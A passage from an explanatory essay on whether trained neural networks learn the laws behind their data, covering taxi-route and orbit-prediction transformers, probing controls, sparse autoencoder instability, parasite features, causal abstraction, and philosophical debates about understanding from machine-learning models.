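The random-walk model was trained on the most data, so variety may not be the only reason it succeeded. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the second model was trained on about ten times as many routes as the first and did no better.

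Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random errors to true routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's representation of the city was incoherent.

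In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. They could read 99.6% of intersections from its vectors with at least 90% accuracy. To look for streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. They also found a "goal compass" that represents the direction of the destination. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

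On their account, the model has a good map but sometimes fails to track its current intersection. It represents thousands of intersections as directions that overlap in a small part of the vector space, an example of superposition. On long journeys far from the destination, which training almost never included, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and signals for other intersections can promote illegal turns. Removing the interfering signals reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

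This explains the strange map better than a missing or incoherent map inside the model would. It also weakens the compression test. Of the 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, 94 failed the test, even though the vectors gave the correct shared intersection for every pair. But the model's directions would still get a passenger lost, so Vafa and colleagues were right that directions can be good on average but unreliable, even if they misidentified the cause.

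### Testing what a model carries over to new tasks

The taxi tests compare a model's outputs with the rules of its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead test what a model learns from a small amount of new data. Any learner must extrapolate from limited examples, and its tendency to prefer some extrapolations over others is its inductive bias. Their inductive-bias probe works as follows:

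1. Choose a candidate account of the world that assigns a state to every input. For Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board.
2. Make many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state. For example, give each board a random label of 0 or 1, so that two lists leading to the same board get the same label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
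4. Record what each copy predicts for the same set of new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with the same state receive the same predictions, and whether inputs with different states often receive different ones.

The last step gives two scores, each rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always output 1 would do well on the first score and badly on the second. In a simple game with five positions on a line, a transformer that always made legal moves scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An older recurrent design scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the design of a network also affects the result.

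A model can score low on arbitrary labels and still have something useful to carry over to other tasks. Training on Othello left the transformer's first score at 0.70, almost unchanged from 0.71 for an untrained copy, and lowered the second. But the trained model learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained copy.

### Orbits without Newton's law

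Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

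For the inductive-bias probe, the researchers made 100 datasets whose outputs depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force and used an automatic search to find a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they instead gave a simple predictor the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

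The force is hard to predict from a planet's positions because it depends on the planet's mass, which has little effect on them. The planet's acceleration is G times the sun's mass divided by r², so a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it failed in much the same way.

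Fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the failure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and argued that the extra training overwrote physical information the model already had. The fine-tuned model lost quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. When they froze the weights and used linear probes instead, they recovered the inverse-square relation. In their tests, correlations with the true physical quantities could exceed 0.90 with frozen weights and fall to about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

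This objection is serious if we want to know what the original model represents. It matters less if we want to know whether the model can apply what it represents to a new task, because adapting to the task is then part of the test. If a little more training erases the model's representation of a law, that representation is of limited use to an engineer who wants to build on the model.

### Two internal models for the same orbits

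Predicting an orbit accurately doesn't require knowing the force that shapes it. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses long before Isaac Newton explained why. A predictor can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue along it, or it can calculate the sun's pull and work out the next position from that.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, produced both kinds of model. They first found a fault in the earlier experiment, which had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens started with unrelated vectors, and even after training, these vectors gave only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to recover from its own errors.

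They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

The reason lies in the mathematics. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

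r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A model with only two positions has too little data to average out noise by fitting a long curve, so calculating the acceleration is a natural solution. With 100 positions, it can use the shape of the whole orbit.

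The transformer with the longer history also predicted more accurately, even though it was the less Newtonian of the two. This is a counterexample to the idea that better prediction brings a model closer to the underlying law.

The evidence that the other transformer learned Newtonian gravity has limits too. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the model never had to learn how gravity depends on mass. The linear probes show that the model represents the force, but not that it uses the force to predict the next position.

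### What decides between the cases?

Whether an accurate predictor has learned the laws behind its data depends largely on how much of the hidden state it needs for its training task. Othello-GPT needs most of the board to find the legal moves, but two different boards can have the same legal moves, and confusing them doesn't make the next prediction less accurate. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello models tended to treat such boards alike. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one.

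Beckmann and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. They consider this useful because a model that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. A model with a detailed map can therefore also group intersections this way, so finding the grouping doesn't show that the model lacks finer distinctions.

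The variety of the data determines which shortcuts fail during training. Random walks and random Othello games include situations that sensible drivers and good players avoid. Reanalysis records one planet over a few decades, so weather models may be more like the Othello model trained on championship games, which is consistent with their trouble with unprecedented storms.

Researchers may say a model has "learned a law" when it represents a quantity, when it uses that quantity for its original task, or when it extends it to new tasks. The taxi model represents the streets and uses that representation, but it becomes unreliable on unusual journeys. Frozen probes detect the inverse-square relation in the orbit model, but the fine-tuned model does not apply it.

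Language models can also learn a law as a piece of text. In a small 2025 test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models predicted most of the remaining values poorly, although their training text contained plenty of physics.

Predictive success can still rule out some explanations. No model could predict the 36-belief process optimally if it kept only the odds for the next token. But success can't distinguish between internal models that make the same predictions on the available data, such as the ellipse and the force. To do that, researchers need cases where the predictions differ, such as a simulated planet given a sudden push. A transformer that uses only the last two positions should recover as soon as both come from the new orbit, whereas one that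 fits an ellipse to 100 positions should keep making errors until most of the old ones have dropped out of its history.

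## How can an interpretation of a model be wrong?

Two explanations of a trained model can fit every experiment so far and still contradict each other. An explanation can also fit because the researchers' own tools produced the pattern it describes. Researchers have exposed many of these errors by applying a method where it ought to fail and checking whether it succeeds anyway.

### Probes that memorise

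Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it can succeed by memorising them. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that reads parts of speech from a language model's activation vectors. The probe may learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", whether or not the model represents anything about verbs.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task has three steps:

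1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random label. "Walk" might become a preposition wherever it occurs.
2. Relabel the same texts in this way and train the same kind of probe on them.
3. Calculate selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. If it gets 95% of the real labels right and 90% of the random ones, memorisation could explain nearly all of its success. Memorisation is a much poorer explanation if the probe gets only 40% of the random labels right. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity, meaning a small gap between the two scores, as inconclusive, because the property may be present even though this probe can't show it.

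Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them. But control tasks can mislead too, because they assume that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Vectors that identify each word clearly make any word-by-word labelling easier to learn, so part of that success comes from the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Control tasks would rank it as the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

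More recent controls measure how well a probe could do using only a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a problem when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they beat it by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

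A similar control would suit weather models. Cyclones occur in certain seas at certain times of year, and a probe might learn only that. Researchers could shuffle the cyclone labels at each mesh node among dates in the same month, which would preserve how often cyclones occur there in that month but break the link to actual storms. If the probe did just as well on the shuffled labels, it would have learned only where and when cyclones usually occur.

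### Readable features in an untrained network

Sparse autoencoders have no labels to memorise, but they can find features that don't come from training, as MacMillan and Ouellette saw with daily cycles in an untrained GraphCast. Thomas Heap and three colleagues compared trained and untrained language models, and their result is the title of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

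Such metrics usually rely on a second language model. It reads passages that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher score.

Even in an untrained network, an autoencoder can find readable features that come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned. Random weights scramble the input the same way every time. The word "storm" always enters as the same vector, and its vectors are likely to stay similar through the random layers. The autoencoder can then find a direction for "storm", and the description "the word storm" will accurately predict that direction's activity.

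*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier version of the paper, titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title locates the problem in the scores rather than in the autoencoders. That seems fair, because a feature for a single word is easier to describe than one for irony, so a trained model could have far richer features without scoring higher.

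The remedy is to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model as well, and report how the trained model's results differ. This works only if the measure used can distinguish the two models. How easy a feature is to interpret is a poor measure. It would be more demanding to test whether the feature detects something that depends on context, or how much it affects a sensible prediction.

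### A different dictionary each time

The seed determines the random numbers from which an autoencoder's training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their seed. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one of the small networks inside Llama 3 8B, those with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. They saw the same instability in three language models and on two datasets. Autoencoders with the TopK rule, which researchers have also used for GraphCast, depended more on the seed than an older type did, even when both used equally few features at a time.

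Different dictionaries can describe the same thing. Suppose some of a model's vectors lie in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with the directions

(1, 0) and (0, 1),

and another with

(0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

Two different pairs of axes can each reproduce any vector in a plane exactly, even if no direction in one pair matches a direction in the other. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others in which features that varied with the seed still spanned reproducible subspaces. Where this happens, researchers can say that the model keeps certain information in the plane, but not that either pair of axes is the one the model uses.

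Dictionary size matters too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the hope that autoencoders would uncover a complete list of indivisible features, something like a table of chemical elements. By stitching together autoencoders of different sizes, they showed that the lists were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. Many of these directions split into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. To take an invented example from weather,

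d(Atlantic hurricane) ≈ 0.8 d(cyclone) + 0.6 d(Atlantic).

The limit on active features encourages such combinations. GraphCast's main autoencoder can use up to 32 features at each node, and using one feature for "Atlantic hurricane" instead of two leaves room for another. A larger dictionary has more room for combined features, so whether "Atlantic hurricane" counts as a feature depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task, or looking for another way to find the basic units.

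Training several autoencoders and keeping the features that recur, as Liu and colleagues did for cyclones, makes the features much less arbitrary. But a feature may recur because it is common in the input, in which case it would also recur in an untrained network, so checking for recurrence is most useful when combined with a comparison to an untrained network.

### Interventions that create their own pathway

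An intervention can mislead too, even though it changes what the model does, because the change may affect the output by a route that the model does not normally use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen when an automatic search chooses the direction to alter. Boguraev and Mahowald, who worked on the filler-gap experiment, co-wrote the paper.

They begin with an ordinary English model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Now add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. The model's behaviour can't change. Write its state as (gender, number), with −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and suppose that

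the man = (−2, −1), the woman = (2, −1).

Take a direction a halfway between the two axes, a = (0.71, 0.71), and apply the replacement formula from the filler-gap experiment. The base b is "the man" and the source s is "the woman":

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a = (−2, −1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1).

The swap has changed the number entry to +1, so the model writes "are", even though the two subjects differ only in gender. A researcher might conclude that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the gender neuron affects nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, which links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

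They found one in a real model, Pythia-1B, using sentences whose subjects were all singular. Altering a single direction gave inconsistent results. When the search could also stretch and skew a plane within the space of activation vectors, it found a way to make the model prefer plural verbs by swapping in feminine subjects.

That rule does no harm because nobody would believe it. The second case is more troubling because it looks like a real discovery. Llama 3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it might carry the one, as children learn to do. The search found a plane that seemed to contain the carry. For example, the ones digits carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so transferring the "no carry" value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Interventions like this usually produced the expected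 change.

The researchers then removed the plane entirely. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. The drop is slightly larger than chance would explain, but far smaller than one would expect if carrying depended on the plane. They could also use the carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which would not be expected of a genuine carry.

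Removing the suspected feature is therefore a valuable check on the result of swapping it, and a map of the plane also helps. For genuine agreement in number, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, whereas for the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

Geometry alone may not show whether an interpretation is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which an intervention combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature can lie partly along an ignored direction. For instance, a model might represent number along (0.8, 0.6) while later layers read only the first entry. Sutter and colleagues answer that the problem is the link between causally unrelated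 directions, but they admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define for a neural network. English grammar determines what is unrelated in the gender case, but other cases may have no such guide.

The filler-gap result could have the same problem. Its directions transferred to new constructions, which a memorised trick would be unlikely to do. But a direction that linked "this sentence has a filler" to "predict a full stop" could in principle also transfer, even if the model did not normally connect the two.

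### When later layers repair the damage

Removing a feature can mislead in the opposite way, by making an important part of the model look unimportant. Sutter and colleagues cite studies by McGrath and others (2023) and by Rushing and Nanda (2024), which suggest that language models can compensate for parts that researchers remove.

Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points. One attention head contributes 3 of these, a later head contributes 0.5 and the rest of the model contributes 1.5. When a researcher removes the first head, the later head's contribution rises to 2.5 in response. The lead falls to 4, so the first head appears to contribute only 1 point.

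To measure the earlier head's direct contribution, the researcher can remove it while holding the later head at 0.5, its value in the normal run. The lead then falls to 2, which reveals the missing 3 points. Both results are correct, but only this one isolates the head's direct contribution. The other measures how well the model works without it. However, holding later values fixed can put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

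Compensation also weakens the evidence about carrying. Sutter and colleagues concede that the small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that Llama ignores the plane. A weather model has even more opportunity to compensate. If someone removed a cyclone feature from one layer of GraphCast, later layers might recover the storm from its winds and pressure, and the next six-hour step would start from a forecast that still contained it.

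### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Even if every intervention works as intended, more than one explanation may survive. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations by computer. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this, including

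(A or B) and not (A and B),

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

If both inputs are 1, both methods give 0, but the first method's intermediate values are 1 and 1, while the second's are 0 and 0. So one might expect that looking inside a network would show which method it uses.

The trained network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in these circuits a logic gate consistent with its activity. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

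A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it takes these values:

| Inputs | Neuron's value |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9 |
| 1, 1 | 1.6 |

The neuron computes "or" if we count every value above 0.5 as 1, but "and" if we raise the threshold to 1.2. We can't choose between these thresholds from the values alone.

Starting from the algorithms did not show which one the network used. The researchers took only two ways of computing XOR and looked for places in the network where swapping values would have exactly the effects expected under each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

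Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

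These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network may also contain two working circuits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku has two pathways for naming a state capital, in which case both descriptions would be accurate. And a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not do so within the full network.

Even so, the mapping between a network and an algorithm is not unique, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. In these experiments, looking for the simplest explanation did not single one out. Researchers could instead accept several explanations, as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe motion with different quantities and make identical predictions. That may be enough for an engineer who only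 wants to control the network, but it does not support a claim that the network computes "or" before "and".

### Can any algorithm match any network?

Méloux and colleagues counted individual explanations, while *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction, the framework behind many of these tests. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and a mapping from the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs. If the network's output always changes as the algorithm predicts, they say the network implements the algorithm.

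For example, a language model should continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If researchers replace its value here, "second", with the value "first" from another sentence, the answer should change to "Kristi".

The proof shows that this test always succeeds if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. In outline, it goes as follows:

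1. Different inputs produce different vectors at every layer, so each vector identifies its input, like a serial number.
2. The mapping can therefore look up the input and work out what value the algorithm's variable should have. It writes this value in a reserved slot.
3. The researcher swaps the contents of the slot between two inputs. The slot and the remaining information now determine the answer the algorithm would give.
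4. For every possible answer, some vector makes the rest of the network produce it. The mapping translates the altered information back into such a vector.
5. The network gives the predicted answer.

The mapping does all the computation, and the network only stores the input and produces the output. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the network is large enough for the algorithm and already solves the task.

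In practice, the test succeeded even without the last condition. Sutter and colleagues used flexible mappings, themselves neural networks, on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. They matched the algorithm for names perfectly to models with random weights, and could also match it to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training. The fit of linear mappings followed the model's ability much more closely.

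Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation. Thomas Icard and his co-authors connect this problem to neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived mapping, but argue that not every such claim explains something. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new circumstances.

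Icard and his co-authors illustrate this with a child who is shown two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, and has to say whether the pairs match, that is, whether both are "same" or both are "different". If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Success would support the explanation, and failure would show that it was too broad. They cite a 2025 study in which Huang and others applied the idea to language models. Using only linear mappings, Huang and others found that locating a model's variables helped to predict whether the model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

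The flexible mappings also failed on some new inputs. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed in a further experiment where the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn one from limited data or that it will work on other inputs.

Restricting the mapping and testing it on new inputs therefore make the claim less trivial, but neither fully solves the problem. *Parasite Features* shows that linear mappings can also mislead, and a search limited to them will miss anything a network represents non-linearly. New inputs help most when they differ in kind from the old ones. Another check is to fit the same type of mapping to an untrained copy of the model. If it fits equally well there, the match is little evidence of what the model learned.

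### Methods on trial

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. They simulated the chip and treated three video games as its behaviours. In one experiment, they disabled transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games.

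The transistors whose removal stops only Donkey Kong take part in simple operations such as addition, which any program might use. The usual reasoning would label them Donkey Kong transistors. Although the intervention was clean and the result repeatable, that interpretation is wrong because it describes the parts in terms of the games.

The equivalent for neural networks is a network built to run a known algorithm. Olah and colleagues set the weights of their artificial curve detectors by hand. Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind published in 2023, turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. An interpretability team could receive such a network without being told its algorithm, try to work the algorithm out, and compare their answer with the real one. They should also receive networks that lack the algorithm they are looking for, because a method that reports finding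 it in every network is useless.

Success on these networks would be necessary but not sufficient, because hand-built networks are usually tidier than trained ones. The XOR networks, by contrast, came from ordinary training, and a computer can search them almost exhaustively, but nobody knows which of the surviving explanations is right.

Researchers could test interpretability methods for weather models on a small network built to move a patch of moist air downwind at a known speed. They could then check whether the methods recovered both the patch and the procedure for moving it. This would be a better test than using a network trained on a simulated atmosphere with known equations, because that network may predict the data without using the equations, as the orbit experiments showed.

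### Names that fit too well

The debate over single neurons showed that people can find a theme in almost any list. They also tend to publish the features they can name. For instance, MacMillan and Ouellette describe the strongest daily features in GraphCast as a mixture of interpretable and less interpretable structures, and show some of the interesting ones.

A large dictionary makes coincidences likely. If each of 4,096 features had a one in a thousand chance of resembling some phenomenon by accident, about four would. Smooth cycles are especially easy to match. Two annual cycles of the same shape as a sine wave, with peaks a month apart, have a correlation of

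cos(30°) ≈ 0.87.

A feature that peaks in late winter for any reason at all will therefore resemble the extent of Arctic sea ice.

The problem is worse for weather than for language, because specialists' definitions of a coherent structure can conflict. If a structure only has to be predictable, a large trough in the middle latitudes qualifies, because forecasters can predict its movement days ahead. But air often blows straight through such a trough, so it doesn't qualify if a structure has to carry its air along. A third definition, which MacMillan and Ouellette also mention, depends on how well a short description captures the structure. A researcher can therefore nearly always find a definition that suits the feature they are looking at.

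The best protection is to fix a feature's name and definition before seeing the test data. A second person can then use only the written description to predict where the feature will be active on new maps or in new sentences. To check that the description is specific, the same person can try it on other features. If "moist air rising near the equator" predicts the activity of fifty features equally well, it is too general to explain any one of them. These checks don't remove bias from the choice of which features to name, so readers also need to know how many features the researchers examined and set aside. MacMillan and Ouellette's maps of the 20 most active features are useful here because they show features selected for strong activity rather than ease of interpretation.

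### A checklist for claims about a model

A credible claim about what happens inside a model should report:

- how the same method performs on an untrained copy of the model, and on labels shuffled to preserve the most likely shortcut;
- how many seeds, dictionary sizes and layers the researchers tried, and how often the finding recurred;
- what kinds of mapping the search allowed, and why;
- what happens when the researchers swap the feature, remove it, and make an equally large change in a random direction, with later layers both free to respond and held fixed;
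- predictions made in advance for inputs of a new kind, including the mistakes the model should make;
- at least one rival explanation, and the result that would have favoured it;
- who named the features, using what definitions, and how many features or inputs remained unexplained.

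## Can reading a model teach us something new about the world?

A claim about a model can pass every test in that checklist and still be only a claim about the model. To learn something about the atmosphere or human language from it, we need evidence from outside the model. Philosophers of science disagree about whether we also need a good understanding of the model.

### The link between a model and its target

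In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can use a model to understand something without knowing the details of how the model works. The main obstacle, in her view, is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the system it models.

She starts with a model that is easy to understand. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences alone could racially segregate a neighbourhood. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if five of them differ from it (62.5%) and moves if six do (75%). The board ends up segregated even though the rule allows every coin to stay where it is outnumbered.

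This is a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies a mechanism that could produce segregation. A how-actually explanation of segregation in a real city would also need evidence that people there have such preferences and move because of them. Researchers found limited evidence of this many years later, by studying people rather than the model.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first distinguishes cancerous from healthy moles in photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.

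The second, Deep Patient, learned from the records of over 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems, but it is often unclear why certain entries in the records go with certain diseases. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspect this is because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested does little to help predict the disease.

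The third network used dating-site photographs to guess whether people were gay or straight. Its developers presented its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and pose, which have nothing to do with hormones. The link between the network's success and the theory is therefore very weak, and a complete account of the network's weights would not strengthen it.

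### Does anyone need to understand the network?

Sullivan argues partly by comparison with ordinary software. A program can calculate 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 by starting from either end, and a climate scientist who uses the result doesn't need to know which.

Her critics reply that everyone knows what that program is meant to calculate, but nobody has a short description of what a neural network calculates. For example, a network might read handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and the standard dataset gives the right answer for 70,000.

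The critics add that a network may predict well for the wrong reasons. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, and the networks still learned the labels. The same kind of network can therefore memorise or generalise, and no complete theory yet explains why it does one rather than the other. Without knowing why a network succeeds, we can't be sure that it relies on whatever produces the phenomenon in the world.

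The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of understanding. An opaque network can help if understanding includes noticing a correlation worth investigating, but knowing why something happens requires much more. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), therefore uses a defined sense of explanatory understanding and examines the conditions under which networks provide it.

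The diabetes example suggests that the link and the network can't be studied entirely separately. To know what Deep Patient's predictions are linked to, researchers had to work out that it was probably relying on doctors' decisions to order tests. This is compatible with Sullivan's position. In a later paper, she writes that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features it bases its decisions on. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find such features, so interpretability can contribute a lot even if she is right.

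### The case of the sea ice

MacMillan and Ouellette found two features in GraphCast that follow the yearly growth and retreat of sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. They suggest that the model infers the ice cover from the weather.

On Sullivan's view, the next step would be to collect evidence that the features correspond to real ice. Her critics would also want to know which inputs activate the features and what the later layers do with them.

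If both investigations succeeded, researchers would know that GraphCast infers sea ice, and that the weather in ERA5 contains enough information to do so. They would not yet know whether the same is true of weather in the real atmosphere. The physics-based model behind ERA5 receives the ice cover as an input, so GraphCast may be detecting that model's version of how ice affects the air. For example, if a climate scientist used the feature to map the ice in 1950, before satellites, the map would probably reproduce any mistake in the ice cover that ECMWF had assumed for that year.

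Less ice usually goes with warmer air, both because open water warms the air and because warm air melts ice. GraphCast could use this correlation without learning which effect matters more, so its weights may not contain that information.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) calls this kind of gap "mechanism uncertainty" and considers it the real obstacle to understanding. She rejects Sullivan's comparison between neural networks and toy models such as Schelling's. A toy model begins with a mechanism and needs data to connect it to the world, whereas a trained network is already connected to data, but nobody knows which causes produced the regularities it learned. Jensen would therefore treat such networks as phenomenological models, which describe what happens without explaining why.

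Sullivan defends the comparison in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, arguing that networks, like toy models, can be useful even though they bear little resemblance to their targets. Jensen's description seems to fit GraphCast better. GraphCast is clearly connected to weather data, but a feature that follows the ice does not show why the ice and the air change together.

### What kind of explanation is this?

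*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies explanations in language-model research by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies this classification to work on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input, and on grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has learned its training examples.

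The state-capital graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku would be fairly easy to place on these axes. It describes features, a level between single weights and the whole model, and it breaks the computation into parts. It covers a finished model rather than its training, and it applies to one prompt. A law relating a model's loss to its size would differ on nearly every axis, since it describes many whole models without breaking them into parts.

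Most findings about GraphCast and Claude are explanations of the first sort, detailed but narrow. Research on how structures form during training extends the period these explanations cover, and comparisons between models make them more general.

The four axes describe explanations of a model, so an explanation could rank well on all four and still have no established connection to human speakers. A better explanation of the model therefore reduces link uncertainty only if someone also studies the target.

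### Newton's law from the motion of the planets

Researchers often test a method of discovery on something already known so that they can check the answer. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tested theirs on gravity in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used the positions of 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They used the first thirty years for training and the last three for validation.

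Their network had one part that took the displacement between two bodies and produced a vector f for the influence of one on the other. It then calculated the acceleration of each body i as

aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ fᵢⱼ, with fᵢⱼ = −fⱼᵢ.

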